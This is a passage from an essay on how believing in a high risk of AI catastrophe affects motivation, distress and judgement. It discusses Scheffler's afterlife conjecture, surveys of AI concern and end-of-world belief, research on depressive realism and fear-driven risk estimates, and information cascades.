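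Scheffler asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He thinks few of us would be indifferent to this just because we would already be dead. Many of our projects would seem less worth pursuing. A cure for cancer, for example, may be a long way off, and most of the value of finding one lies in sparing large numbers of people over a long time. Much the same applies to reforming an institution or protecting the environment, and people would probably be less keen to have children.

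But the asteroid also kills the people we love, and that alone could explain our horror. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody in this world has to die early, but James still imagines apathy spreading. Even sex loses its appeal, and the British government opens national porn shops to keep people interested in it.

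The argument Scheffler builds on these two cases runs roughly as follows:

1. In an infertile world, people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to take part in them and care about them less. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture".
2. Infertility shortens nobody's life. The infertile world differs from ours only in that no new people will arrive.
3. We already know that we and everyone we love will die, and this knowledge does not have the same effect on us.
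4. So there is one respect in which the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Our other activities depend on it more for their importance to us.
5. We don't regard this dependence as a mere quirk of psychology. If someone offered us a drug that made us falsely believe in humanity's future, we would not expect it to make our work worthwhile again. We therefore already assume that the value of much of what we do depends on people really coming after us.

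Scheffler grants that people in the infertile world are distressed partly because they worry about who will look after them when they are old. But he does not find it credible that a supply of nursing robots would let them contemplate humanity's end as calmly as people now contemplate their own deaths.

Scheffler also allows that the assumption in the fifth step may be false. He finds it hard to call a cancer researcher mistaken if she gave up her work. He is less certain about a historian who loses interest in his planned study of Bulgarian military history. The historian may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that his work was worth doing only as part of a human story that continues. Scheffler thinks some things would matter regardless. People would still want relief from severe pain, putting a hotel on a Monopoly square would be no more pointless than before, and friendships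 would probably keep much of their importance.

The argument depends on its first step, which Scheffler simply assumes. It is a guess about how people would behave in a situation nobody has faced, and a novel cannot confirm it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures at Berkeley, thought people would probably respond in different ways. In his published reply, the subject of Oxford University Press's study questions *How the Afterlife Matters*, he claims that we value music, friendship and creative activity at least partly for their own sake, and that painting and writing novels would still be important if we stopped expecting anyone to come after us.

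Religion gives another reason to be cautious about the first step. Scheffler points out that many people sincerely think nothing would matter without a personal life after death, yet most people who don't believe in one carry on "quite nicely". He takes this to show that we depend on future generations far more than on our own survival. But it also shows that people can badly misjudge how losing a belief would affect them. The lives of many atheists are evidence against the believers' prediction, but nobody has yet been able to test Scheffler's prediction about an infertile world.

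Even if the conjecture is a correct prediction, people might be wrong to react that way. Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) discusses how they *ought* to react. Someone who lost every project that depends on future generations might still have enough meaningful projects left to fill a life. Her life then need not be worse overall, though it could still be right for her to lament that nobody will live after her.

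### Everyone knows that humanity will end

Humanity will die out sooner or later, and hardly anyone is discouraged by it. Scheffler discusses a fictional exception, nine-year-old Alvy Singer in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. But if the end of humanity undermines what we do now, it isn't obvious why the date should matter so much.

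Scheffler accepts that it does make a difference to us. To stay calm, we seem to need humanity to last a long time after our deaths, but not forever. He isn't sure we have a reason for this, and suspects we can't fit billions of years into our ordinary thinking about what matters. That may explain why so few people reason like Alvy, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with his reasoning.

Susan Wolf, another of the Berkeley commentators, reversed the comparison in *The Significance of Doomsday*. She suggested that if a distant end gives Alvy no good reason to abandon his homework, perhaps a near one would give us no good reason to abandon our own pursuits. She also thought that people facing extinction might recover from their initial discouragement because they would still have one another to care for.

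Wolf's comparison works better for some activities than for others. A cure for cancer found this century would do enormous good if humanity lasted another million years, but very little if humanity ended a year later. A cancer researcher can therefore laugh at Alvy and still despair at the asteroid without contradicting herself. A walk in the woods doesn't need centuries to be worthwhile. If it's worth taking now, even though humanity will one day end, it's hard to see why it would stop being worth taking if the last people were already alive. History and philosophy fall somewhere in between, depending on how much of their value comes from being read.

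Scheffler's claim about long projects is well founded, because their value depends on the future in an ordinary way. His suggestion that literature, good food and the enjoyment of nature might also come to matter less is much more doubtful, at least as a claim about their value.

### Certainty and a one-in-five chance

The people in Scheffler's two scenarios are certain of what is coming. He is asking how we would react to humanity's end if we were as confident of it as we are of our own deaths. He also says at the start that human life could end suddenly at any time, but that he normally takes its continuation for granted. So by his account, a person can know about some risk of extinction and keep all her motives.

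Ruth's 20% is too high for her to take the future for granted in that way, though it is still far from certainty. Suppose that a project is worth V if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, and that the risk is p. Its expected value is (1 − p)V, which for Ruth is 0.8V. Now suppose that she could do something else instead, worth W whether or not humanity survives. She has reason to switch only if

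W > (1 − p)V, or in other words p > 1 − W/V

If the course she turned down would be worth twice as much to her as whatever she does instead, turning it down makes sense only if the risk is above 50%. Even this calculation overstates the case for turning it down, because it assumes that any catastrophe would come before the course had done her any good.

Long projects are uncertain even without existential risk. A line of cancer research with a 10% chance of producing a treatment has an 8% chance once Ruth allows for her 20% estimate of existential risk, and someone willing to work on it at 10% will rarely quit at 8%. For a colleague who puts the risk at 90%, the chance is 1%, and looking for other work may be sensible. The reason to pursue a long project should therefore weaken roughly in proportion to the risk, rather than disappear as soon as the risk becomes serious.

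Motivation may not change by the amount the arithmetic suggests. Scheffler says we take humanity's future so completely for granted that we seldom notice it. Ruth now thinks about it every day. Her enthusiasm may have depended on not having to, in which case it could fall by much more than a fifth. But that drop would result from a change in her attention, and it would give her no reason to conclude that her work had become pointless.

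An AI catastrophe would also affect people differently from infertility. It might kill Ruth and everyone she loves, so some of her distress could be the ordinary dread that Scheffler chose the infertile world to exclude. Or it might leave people alive under a permanent tyranny. Many strangers would then live after her, but perhaps without the thriving human enterprise he has in mind. Scheffler briefly considers whether a new species of non-human persons could replace us. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts they would seem as good to us as our own survival.

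The biggest difference is that the end is fixed in the two scenarios, whereas people may be able to prevent a real catastrophe. Scheffler calls it "a stroke of good fortune" that humanity's survival is partly under our control, and he mentions work on climate change and nuclear proliferation. He thinks that recognising how much we depend on future people could make us more determined to protect them. Ruth's belief might therefore reduce the value of her other long projects by a fifth but also give her a strong new reason to work on the danger itself.

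That new reason seems to cause most of the trouble Salamon describes. Rest, hot cocoa and afternoons with friends are at the top of her list. Much like Mowshowitz's convert, the people she describes give these things up because their time and money could now do something enormously important. If they were losing heart because humanity was doomed, we would expect their long-term projects to go first. Scheffler expects comfort and pleasure to be the least affected in that case, and friendship to hold up fairly well.

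High stakes can motivate a person even if she thinks catastrophe is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity implies an expected toll of at least 40 million people, which is enough to make someone feel guilty about resting if she believes she could reduce it. The sense that long projects have lost their point depends much more on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance were 99% and there were nothing left to try, guilt would make little sense, and the apathy in James's novel would make more. So a person whose estimate kept rising might feel less guilty about resting and be less able to see why she should get up. Nobody who replied to Salamon describes that change, so for now it is only a prediction.

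## How common distress is and what the surveys measure

Salamon's conversations show that believing in an existential risk can upset people badly, but not how often it does. The available survey figures measure very different things, and hardly any of them measures distress about a catastrophe. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, a third of respondents in another survey expected the world to end in their lifetime, and 96% of participants in a Saudi study of anxiety about AI showed a fear of death.

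A person can believe that a risk is high without feeling anything about it. She is concerned if she sees a problem and would like somebody to deal with it, distressed if the thought often makes her frightened or miserable, and impaired if those feelings stop her from sleeping, working or seeing her friends. Ruth, whose estimate is 20%, thinks the risk is high and would probably tell a pollster that she is concerned. She is distressed some weeks and not others. If she started missing work because she had been up all night reading forecasts, she would also be impaired.

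One of these doesn't have to lead to the next. Someone can want strict laws on AI without dwelling on it in their own time, and a risk of only 1% to a friend's spouse shook Hutchinson.

### Expecting the end of the world

The one-in-three figure measures belief. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. About a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime.

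Respondents meant different things by the end of the world. Matthew Billet, the psychologist who led the study, explains in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people have human extinction in mind, while others think of civilisation collapsing or being transformed, sometimes into a utopia. A believer who expects God to restore the Earth for the righteous is looking forward to a good outcome.

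The researchers deliberately included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, so the sample doesn't represent the US population. But the result is in line with other polls. Pew Research Center reported in 2022 that about four in ten American adults thought humanity was living in the end times, which is a vaguer claim because the end times could last a long time. According to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), the nonreligious participants in Billet's study thought the end was further away than the religious groups did. Many of the third who thought the end was near were therefore probably thinking of prophecy and had never looked at a forecast about AI.

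Billet and his colleagues then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk to consider: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included AI and disinformation. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these measures included spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

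The questionnaire covers five dimensions of belief about the end of the world, and they relate to people's answers in different ways:

| Dimension | What it measures | What tends to go with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing global risks as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Seeing global risks as more severe and, in people who also think the end is near, more support for extreme action |
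| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | More willingness to accept drastic government and economic measures |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will turn out to be good | More tolerance of the risk, but also more support for extreme action |

The result in the last row puzzled the researchers, since people who expect the end to be good have little obvious reason to prevent it. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or a tendency to believe conspiracy theories explained it, and neither did.

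The first row counts against the common assumption that people who think the end is near stop caring about the future. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change, but his survey didn't test this. Its main result on how near people think the end is suggests the opposite, at least for what people say they would support.

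The relationships remained when the researchers controlled for traits such as neuroticism and political conservatism, but they are fairly modest. StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were.

The study is less informative about distress. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime fear global risks more than others do. But he also said that someone who expects a utopia afterwards and thinks her own actions matter can tolerate threats that distress other people, so a person can be sure that the world will end soon without being distressed by it.

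### Concern about AI

The best figures on concern come from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults said they were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 9% were more excited. Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned, a majority for the first time.

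The question does not mention extinction, so someone who is frustrated with customer-service chatbots can give the same answer as someone who expects AI to kill her children. Concern about jobs probably explains a large part of the response, since 71% of the same sample expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a separate February survey of 5,119 adults, in which more people expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one, and majorities thought it was advancing too quickly. These results measure beliefs rather than distress, and they too cover harms of any size.

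Concern also varies with politics. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share in each party who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats, fell by 14 among conservative Republicans, and hardly changed among moderates in both parties. All of these groups lived through the same AI progress, so it is hard to explain the opposite shifts if people were responding only to how dangerous AI looked.

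Journalists nevertheless use the Pew figures as evidence of anxiety. The Argentine news site Infobae wrote in October 2026 that AI anxiety had reached therapists' consulting rooms and that the data confirmed it, citing the 52%. That figure is only the share of Americans who lean towards concern, most of whom presumably don't need therapy for it.

Thriveworks' *Survey* comes closer to measuring distress. It found that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety in 2026. But Thriveworks sells therapy, so it has an interest in the result, and people can name a source of anxiety that bothers them very little. The company also mentions a *JAMA Network Open* study of more than 20,000 American adults, in which heavier users of AI had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Those users may or may not think AI is dangerous.

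### The 96% who feared death

*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. It reports that 96% feared death, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness. The paper attributes these fears to the rapid progress of AI and warns of a possible "psychological pandemic".

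The researchers used an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements, based on the theologian Paul Tillich's account of existential anxiety. They adapted it by putting the phrase "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each statement, leaving the original wording unchanged. One of the two statements on death is "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." Someone who has feared death since childhood could honestly answer yes to this with or without the extra phrase.

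90% said yes to that statement. The other statement was about being prepared for death and therefore not anxious, and 62% said no to it. The headline figure is higher than either, so the researchers seem to have counted anyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one.

We can't tell from the survey whether AI contributed to the fear of death, because there was no comparison group, such as people who answered the same statements without the phrase about AI. The nearest substitute is within the sample, where 143 people said they were unaware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT, so those developments can hardly have frightened them. Yet 138 of them (97%) counted as afraid of death, compared with 60 of the 65 people (92%) who had tried ChatGPT. The two groups' average total scores were almost identical, at 8.62 and 8.65 out of 13.

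Some of the answers are also hard to believe. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of mental illness, yet 82% of those who remained said no to the statement "I know life has meaning". Confusion is a more likely explanation than mass despair, because the statement began with recent developments in AI and the mostly Saudi sample was answering in English.

The study also has more ordinary problems. It recruited participants through social media, and three-quarters of them were 30 or younger. The paper's text reports that 41% of participants used AI every day, but its table lists two people who did.

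The best evidence of a connection with AI is that people who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work scored 9.35 on average, while those who strongly disagreed scored 5.85. But anxious people are more likely to agree that they will lose their job, whatever the threat. At most, the 96% figure measures distress about death among 300 people, and nobody investigated what caused that distress.

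### What therapists hear

Therapists are much better placed to recognise distress, and in the autumn of 2026 several told reporters they were seeing more of it. Jenny and Justin Matthews, who treat anxiety, say in CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) that more of their clients are now anxious about AI. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* reports that Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the New York Times she had never seen "an existential threat like this" in her career.

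Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She compared it to a thorn in her shoe that kept pricking her whatever she was doing. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder, as Barnard does, and said her mind tricks her into feeling that she will be safe from a danger if she keeps thinking about it.

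The closest thing to a figure for how common this distress is comes from Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology. She asked a group of psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether clients brought them existential worries about AI, and about half said yes. This doesn't show what share of clients have such worries, since a psychologist with 40 clients could have said yes even if only one had raised them.

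These reports also use "existential" in more than one sense. The psychiatrist Tracy Foose told the Washington Post that she felt a form of existential terror when she realised that someone could fake a video of her convincing enough to fool even her. That is a horrible thought, but such a video wouldn't threaten human survival. Infobae's account of the same article quotes Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, as saying that most distress about AI concerns more immediate things. The most widespread worry in Infobae's account is losing one's job.

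Online forums have a similar limitation. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit groups, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. They put 146 posts under the theme of alignment and existential risk, and found that fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. However, a language model labelled the emotions, and people who write in a group called AIDangers are self-selected. The posts show that some people write fearfully about AI, and the therapists' reports show that some are in real distress, but neither gives a rate for the population.

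### When worry becomes impairment

Psychiatrists are often most concerned with how the worry affects the rest of a person's life. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for clinicians, describes five kinds of anxiety about AI. People may worry about keeping up with the technology, losing their job or role, being watched or judged by systems in ways they can't understand, the blurring line between people and machines, or the survival of humanity.

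AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis, and Jo doesn't recommend making it one yet. She treats it as a source of stress that can trigger or worsen anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive symptoms, especially in people who are already vulnerable. In a study she cites of 217 Romanian adults, stress about AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms and just under 10% of the variation in depressive symptoms. The study used a general measure of technology stress and surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether the stress or the symptoms came first.

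The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, the best-known questionnaire on AI anxiety, has four parts. They cover having to learn about AI, losing one's job to it, the blind spots of a society that depends on it, and machines that seem human. No part specifically measures the fear that everyone will die, so a bookkeeper who dreads new software could score higher than someone who fears human extinction.

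Jo advises clinicians to judge impairment by looking for disturbed sleep, worse performance at work or in studies, social withdrawal and suicidal thoughts. Jo also advises them to check whether the patient avoids AI-related tasks or keeps searching for news about AI, and whether the patient's fears have become fixed and unrealistic.

Jo also wants clinicians to decide whether the fear is out of proportion to the actual threat. This is reasonable advice for a patient who believes a chatbot is spying on her, but it is much harder to apply to one who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, because informed estimates run from close to zero to 80%. The clinician doesn't have to settle the probability before judging impairment, because a patient who hasn't slept properly for a month is impaired whatever the right figure is.

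Jo notes that the field is still lacking research on how common AI anxiety is in the general population, so there is no good figure for how many people are impaired by fear of an AI catastrophe.

### Earlier surveys on climate change and nuclear war

Researchers on climate change have at least asked about daily life. In 2021, Hickman, Marks and colleagues published *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change*, a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. It is older evidence about a different danger, but it is useful here because it asked the same people about all four things:

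- 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, which is a belief.
- 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, which is concern and perhaps, for some, distress.
- More than half said it made them feel sad, anxious, angry or powerless, which is distress.
- More than 45% said their feelings about it had a negative effect on their daily lives, which is impairment on a generous definition.

The definition is broad because trouble with any one of several activities, from eating and sleeping to having fun, was enough to meet it. Nobody assessed these young people clinically. A researcher who wanted a high or a low figure for "climate anxiety" could get either from the same survey.

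A later survey, *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024), had similar results among nearly 16,000 Americans in the same age range. About 58% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 38% said their feelings about it negatively affected their daily lives. Some young people would plausibly report similar effects from worry about AI, though climate change had been in their schoolbooks for years and many had experienced floods or heatwaves.

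The nuclear studies of the 1980s concern a danger more like AI, since the catastrophe might be sudden and kill nearly everyone. Jerald Bachman, who helped run a large annual survey of American high-school seniors, found that the share who often worried about nuclear war roughly quadrupled between the mid-1970s and 1982, to about three in ten. This measures how often students worried, and a teenager could worry often without losing sleep.

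In a later study, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults*, Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) questioned Finnish high-school students shortly before the Gulf War of 1991 and examined them again five years later. Those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression or an anxiety disorder. Measuring the fear first is an advantage over a single survey. But the study can't establish its title's claim that the fear increases the risk, because something else about those students, such as a difficult home, could have led to both the fear and the disorder.

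### Anxious people and accurate people

None of this research shows that seeing a danger accurately makes people distressed. One reason is that anxious people may seek out bad news. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 are anxious, and that reading about AI risk has no effect on anybody's mood. If 60% of the anxious people and 20% of the others read about it, there will be 12 anxious readers and 16 others. In a survey, 43% of the readers would be anxious, compared with 11% of everyone else (8 out of 72). Reading would seem to have made people nearly four times as likely to be anxious.

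Anxiety can also be both a cause and a result of reading news about AI. Jo describes patients who search repeatedly for news about AI to calm themselves, find something catastrophic and become more anxious. The news causes some of the harm to these patients, but a less anxious person might have read the same article once and not searched for more.

The other reason is that nobody measured whether people's beliefs about the risk were accurate. Respondents didn't give a probability in either the Pew survey or the Saudi questionnaire. A third of Billet's participants did say they expected the world to end in their lifetime, but many of them were probably too confident. Few informed estimates of the risk from AI are high enough to support that expectation, even with other dangers added. If one of these people is distressed, her distress may come from a mistake, and a more accurate view would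 give her less to fear.

Jo cites a study in which people who knew more about AI were less anxious about it. The study defined knowledge as the ability to understand, use and evaluate AI. Someone can do all three well and still estimate the chance of extinction poorly, so the result doesn't show that seeing the risk clearly makes people calmer. Thompson's clients in Silicon Valley, mostly successful people in the technology industry, presumably understand AI better than most, and they worry about the future of humanity as well as their careers.

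In a better study, researchers would ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is, how they feel and how well they are sleeping. They would then give a randomly chosen half better information about the risk, and ask everyone the same questions some months later. This would show whether people who raised their estimates went on to sleep worse, though not whose estimate was right. Some medical trials have come close to this design, using bad news about a person's own health.

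## Whether fear, despair and urgency distort judgement

Nobody has checked whether the people most distressed about AI are right about the risk. But psychologists have debated for more than forty years whether, more broadly, gloomy people see the world more accurately than cheerful ones. If they do, someone who became miserable after reading about AI could take her misery as a sign that she had understood the risk.

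### Sadder but wiser

The claim comes from an experiment with a button and a green light. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson sorted student volunteers into depressed and non-depressed groups by their self-reported symptoms. In each round a student chose whether to press the button, and the light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards she estimated how much control she had had. The right answer is the difference between two probabilities:

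control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on in 75% of rounds whether or not she presses, her control is zero.

Alloy and Abramson found that depressed students were surprisingly accurate at judging how much control they had over a light, contrary to the theory being tested, which held that depressed people underestimate their influence over events. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had control when they had none, especially if the light came on a lot or they wanted it to. Scholars have cited the paper more than 2,000 times, according to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, and the idea, known as depressive realism, entered popular culture.

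*Illusions of causality* offers a more mundane possible explanation, which is that depressed people tend to be more passive and so may press the button less. Suppose again that the light comes on in 75% of rounds whatever anyone does. An active student who presses in 36 rounds out of 40 sees the light follow her press 27 times, and has only four other rounds to compare. A passive student who presses in 20 rounds sees about 15 lights with the button and 15 without it, which makes it fairly obvious that the button does nothing. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* pursues the same idea. If this explanation is right, the depressed students were no better at judging evidence but happened to collect better evidence by pressing less.

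Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, ran a version of the task with 246 online workers and 134 students, and found no link between depressive symptoms and an illusion of control. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, each person played 40 rounds. For some, a light came on a quarter of the time whatever they did, and for others it came on three-quarters of the time whatever they did. The rest had some control over it. Depression made little difference among the students. In the online group, people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control, the reverse of the 1979 result, though the researchers suspect that anxiety was responsible.

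Alloy told the New York Times, whose report Jordan News reprinted, that the new study was not a direct replication. She said the team had repeated only one of her four experiments, the one with the weakest results. It had measured depression in advance, so people's moods could have changed by the day of the task, and it had asked about the light throughout the task rather than only at the end. Its non-depressed participants also showed no illusion of control. If that is right, it is a serious problem, because the experiment can hardly show whether depressed people are free of an illusion that non-depressed people didn't have either. But Alloy also rejects the popular version of her theory, saying it "simply isn't true" that depressed people perceive the world more accurately in general.

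The largest review of the evidence, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), supports her on that. It combined 151 samples totalling 33,043 people and found that depressed people were, on average, slightly less accurate, by 0.09 of a standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen non-depressed person would be more accurate than a randomly chosen depressed one about 52 or 53 times in 100. Depressed people were more likely to do well on tasks about control, on complex tasks and on judgements about themselves. They were more likely to do badly if the depression was severe, or if the task was simple or involved ambiguous social information. The Asia Research News headline, *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment*, reflects the favourable conditions, although depressed people were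 less accurate on average.

Estimating the risk from AI doesn't fit neatly on either list. The task is complex, which favours depressed people, but it isn't mainly about oneself, which puts them at a disadvantage.

Pressing a button is also very different from making a forecast. A study described in Dolan (2026), *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, tested forecasts more directly by comparing people's probabilities with what happened. Researchers asked 372 adults with either very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms how likely each of 40 everyday events, such as getting a headache or taking a leisure trip, was in the coming month. They repeated the survey after one month and again after two.

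The depressed participants underestimated how many good events they would have, and the others overestimated. More depressed people were also less accurate about bad events, but they didn't consistently expect too many or too few. When something good happened, they readily raised their expectations, but they tended to lower them again by the following month. Once they had changed their minds about a bad event, they were much less likely to change back. If news about AI has the same effect, a depressed reader might forget a reassuring result within weeks and hold on to a frightening one. But the participants were forecasting events in their own lives, such as headaches, and nothing like human extinction, so the findings may not apply to it.

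Feeling low therefore gives Ruth no reason to raise her 20% estimate. A friend who knows she is depressed also has little reason to dismiss it, because such a small average difference is very weak evidence about one person's estimate of one risk.

### Whether cheerful people need illusions

People might need some mistaken beliefs to be cheerful, even if gloom brings no insight. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about their future. They claimed that these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively, perhaps most of all when something threatens them. If Taylor and Brown are right, Ruth may have to choose between accuracy and her well-being.

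Taylor and Brown relied partly on findings that moderately depressed people seemed to have more balanced views of themselves and more realistic views of their control, so the doubts about depressive realism weaken their case too. They also cited the finding that most people rate themselves above average. Most people can be above average, though Taylor and Brown called this logically impossible. If nine drivers have never crashed and the tenth has crashed ten times, nine of them are better than average. Even where a group as a whole must be exaggerating, some of its members are right about themselves, so a woman who thinks she is unusually good with people may be happy because she really is good with them.

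Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, reviewed the logic and the studies for all three illusions and concluded that the claim "remains unproven". In the same journal volume, Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, defended their model and said it had been misunderstood.

Later evidence from Britain suggests that realists do better. *Neither an optimist nor a pessimist be* compares what 1,601 people expected to happen to their finances each year with what did happen, over 18 years. Long-run well-being was 13.5% lower among the most over-optimistic people than among realists, and 21.8% lower among the most over-pessimistic. The paper suggests that people with mistaken expectations make worse decisions, and that the good and bad feelings that come with those expectations may cancel out. For example, someone who borrows because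 they expect a pay rise ends up in debt and disappointed if it never comes. But unhappiness could also cause the pessimism, and people find out every year whether they were right about their finances, which they can't do with extinction.

The illusions Taylor and Brown describe are also about a person's own qualities and life. Even if they were right that people need a rosy view of those, Ruth could overrate her driving, her friends and her chances of promotion and still be accurate about AI.

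### Fear, anger and the wish for relief

Fear differs from depression, and it does seem to change people's estimates of risk. In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and made cautious choices, while angry people judged them optimistically and took more chances. This held whether people were fearful or angry by temperament or the experimenters had put them in that mood. Although anger is unpleasant, angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Their explanation was that fearful people see a situation as uncertain and out of their control, while angry people feel surer of what is happening and more able to do something about it.

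If this carries over to AI, two people who read the same report about a break-in by AI agents might judge the risk differently. A frightened reader would raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A reader who is furious with the company responsible might underrate the danger, even while campaigning against it.

D is the amount by which a person expects her later credence to exceed what her evidence supports. These experiments give her some reason to think that D will be positive if she expects to be frightened. But they compare people in different moods, which doesn't establish who is right. Calm people may start out too optimistic, as the least depressed participants were about their leisure trips, and a little fear could then bring their estimates closer to the truth.

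Research from the COVID-19 pandemic makes that possibility more plausible. In belief-updating experiments, participants typically estimate their own risk of a misfortune, learn how common it is, and estimate their risk again. People usually revise their estimates more when the news is good than when it is bad. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compares 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it. Those tested outside the pandemic showed the usual bias, but it faded in those tested during it, who revised their estimates in a way closer to what probability theory requires.

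However, they did so partly by taking less notice of good news, which doesn't usually make people more rational. If their response to good news had weakened further, they would have become biased towards pessimism. The two groups were also made up of different people, so something other than the pandemic may explain part of the difference.

The wish to feel better can distort judgement in the opposite direction, by leading people to react less to bad news or avoid looking for it. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found that investors check their portfolios less often when markets are flat or falling than when they are rising. This delays finding out what their shares are worth but doesn't change what they own. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz describes people who do something similar with AI. They have taken in the argument but keep it separate from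 the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk did not exist. He says others dramatically overreact.

A frightened person can both search for reassurance and keep checking the threat. In 2023 a content writer with a degree in English literature asked for help on a forum for effective altruists. She had tried ChatGPT, worried about her job and started reading. She first found an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, after which she feared being killed rather than losing her job. She looked for a less pessimistic view and found Yudkowsky, who did not reassure her. For about a month she searched for a more moderate consensus, scanning articles for a sentence saying that most experts believed the worst would not happen, but she never found one. By the time she wrote her post, she was spending every free moment looking up strangers' estimates of when AI would arrive and whether it would kill everyone.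 She compared this to getting diagnoses from about thirty doctors.

Her search could easily have misled her if it had succeeded. Suppose one expert in five is reassuring, and she reads up to ten, stopping at the first who calms her down. She has an 89% chance of finding one (1 − 0.8^10), even though four-fifths of experts are worried. Her relief would mostly reflect her rule for stopping. A reader who kept going until he found someone certain of doom would have the same problem.

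She did better than that. She was looking for a consensus and couldn't find one because none exists. She also reported the less alarming evidence fairly, including a survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction at around 5% and a tournament in which superforecasters put it below 1%. But she skim-read most of what she found because she couldn't follow the technical arguments, and she seems to have learned very little from each new estimate. After the first dozen or so, she might have learned more from understanding why two experts disagreed than from finding another estimate.

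Errors in opposite directions can each lead to a bad decision, even when they average out. Suppose Ruth's evidence supports an estimate of 20%, but she says 30% after a frightening article and 10% after a soothing one. Her average is right, but she may give up her course on the day she says 30% and ignore a useful petition on the day she says 10%.

### Beliefs that spread within a group

The content writer's friends and family thought her worry was ridiculous. People who work on AI risk often have the opposite problem, because nearly everyone around them is worried. Mowshowitz warns them by recalling people he knew who had earlier reorganised their lives around confident predictions that turned out to be very wrong. One of them, Cate Hall, later said so publicly, and another observer counted dozens of similar cases. Mowshowitz blames a "local social information cascade" and asks readers to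 consider whether the same thing is happening again with AI.

An information cascade can happen even if everyone in the group is sensible. Suppose people decide in turn whether disaster is near. Each starts out thinking it 50% likely and has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each announces a verdict but not the evidence, and goes by her own evidence if the earlier verdicts are evenly balanced.

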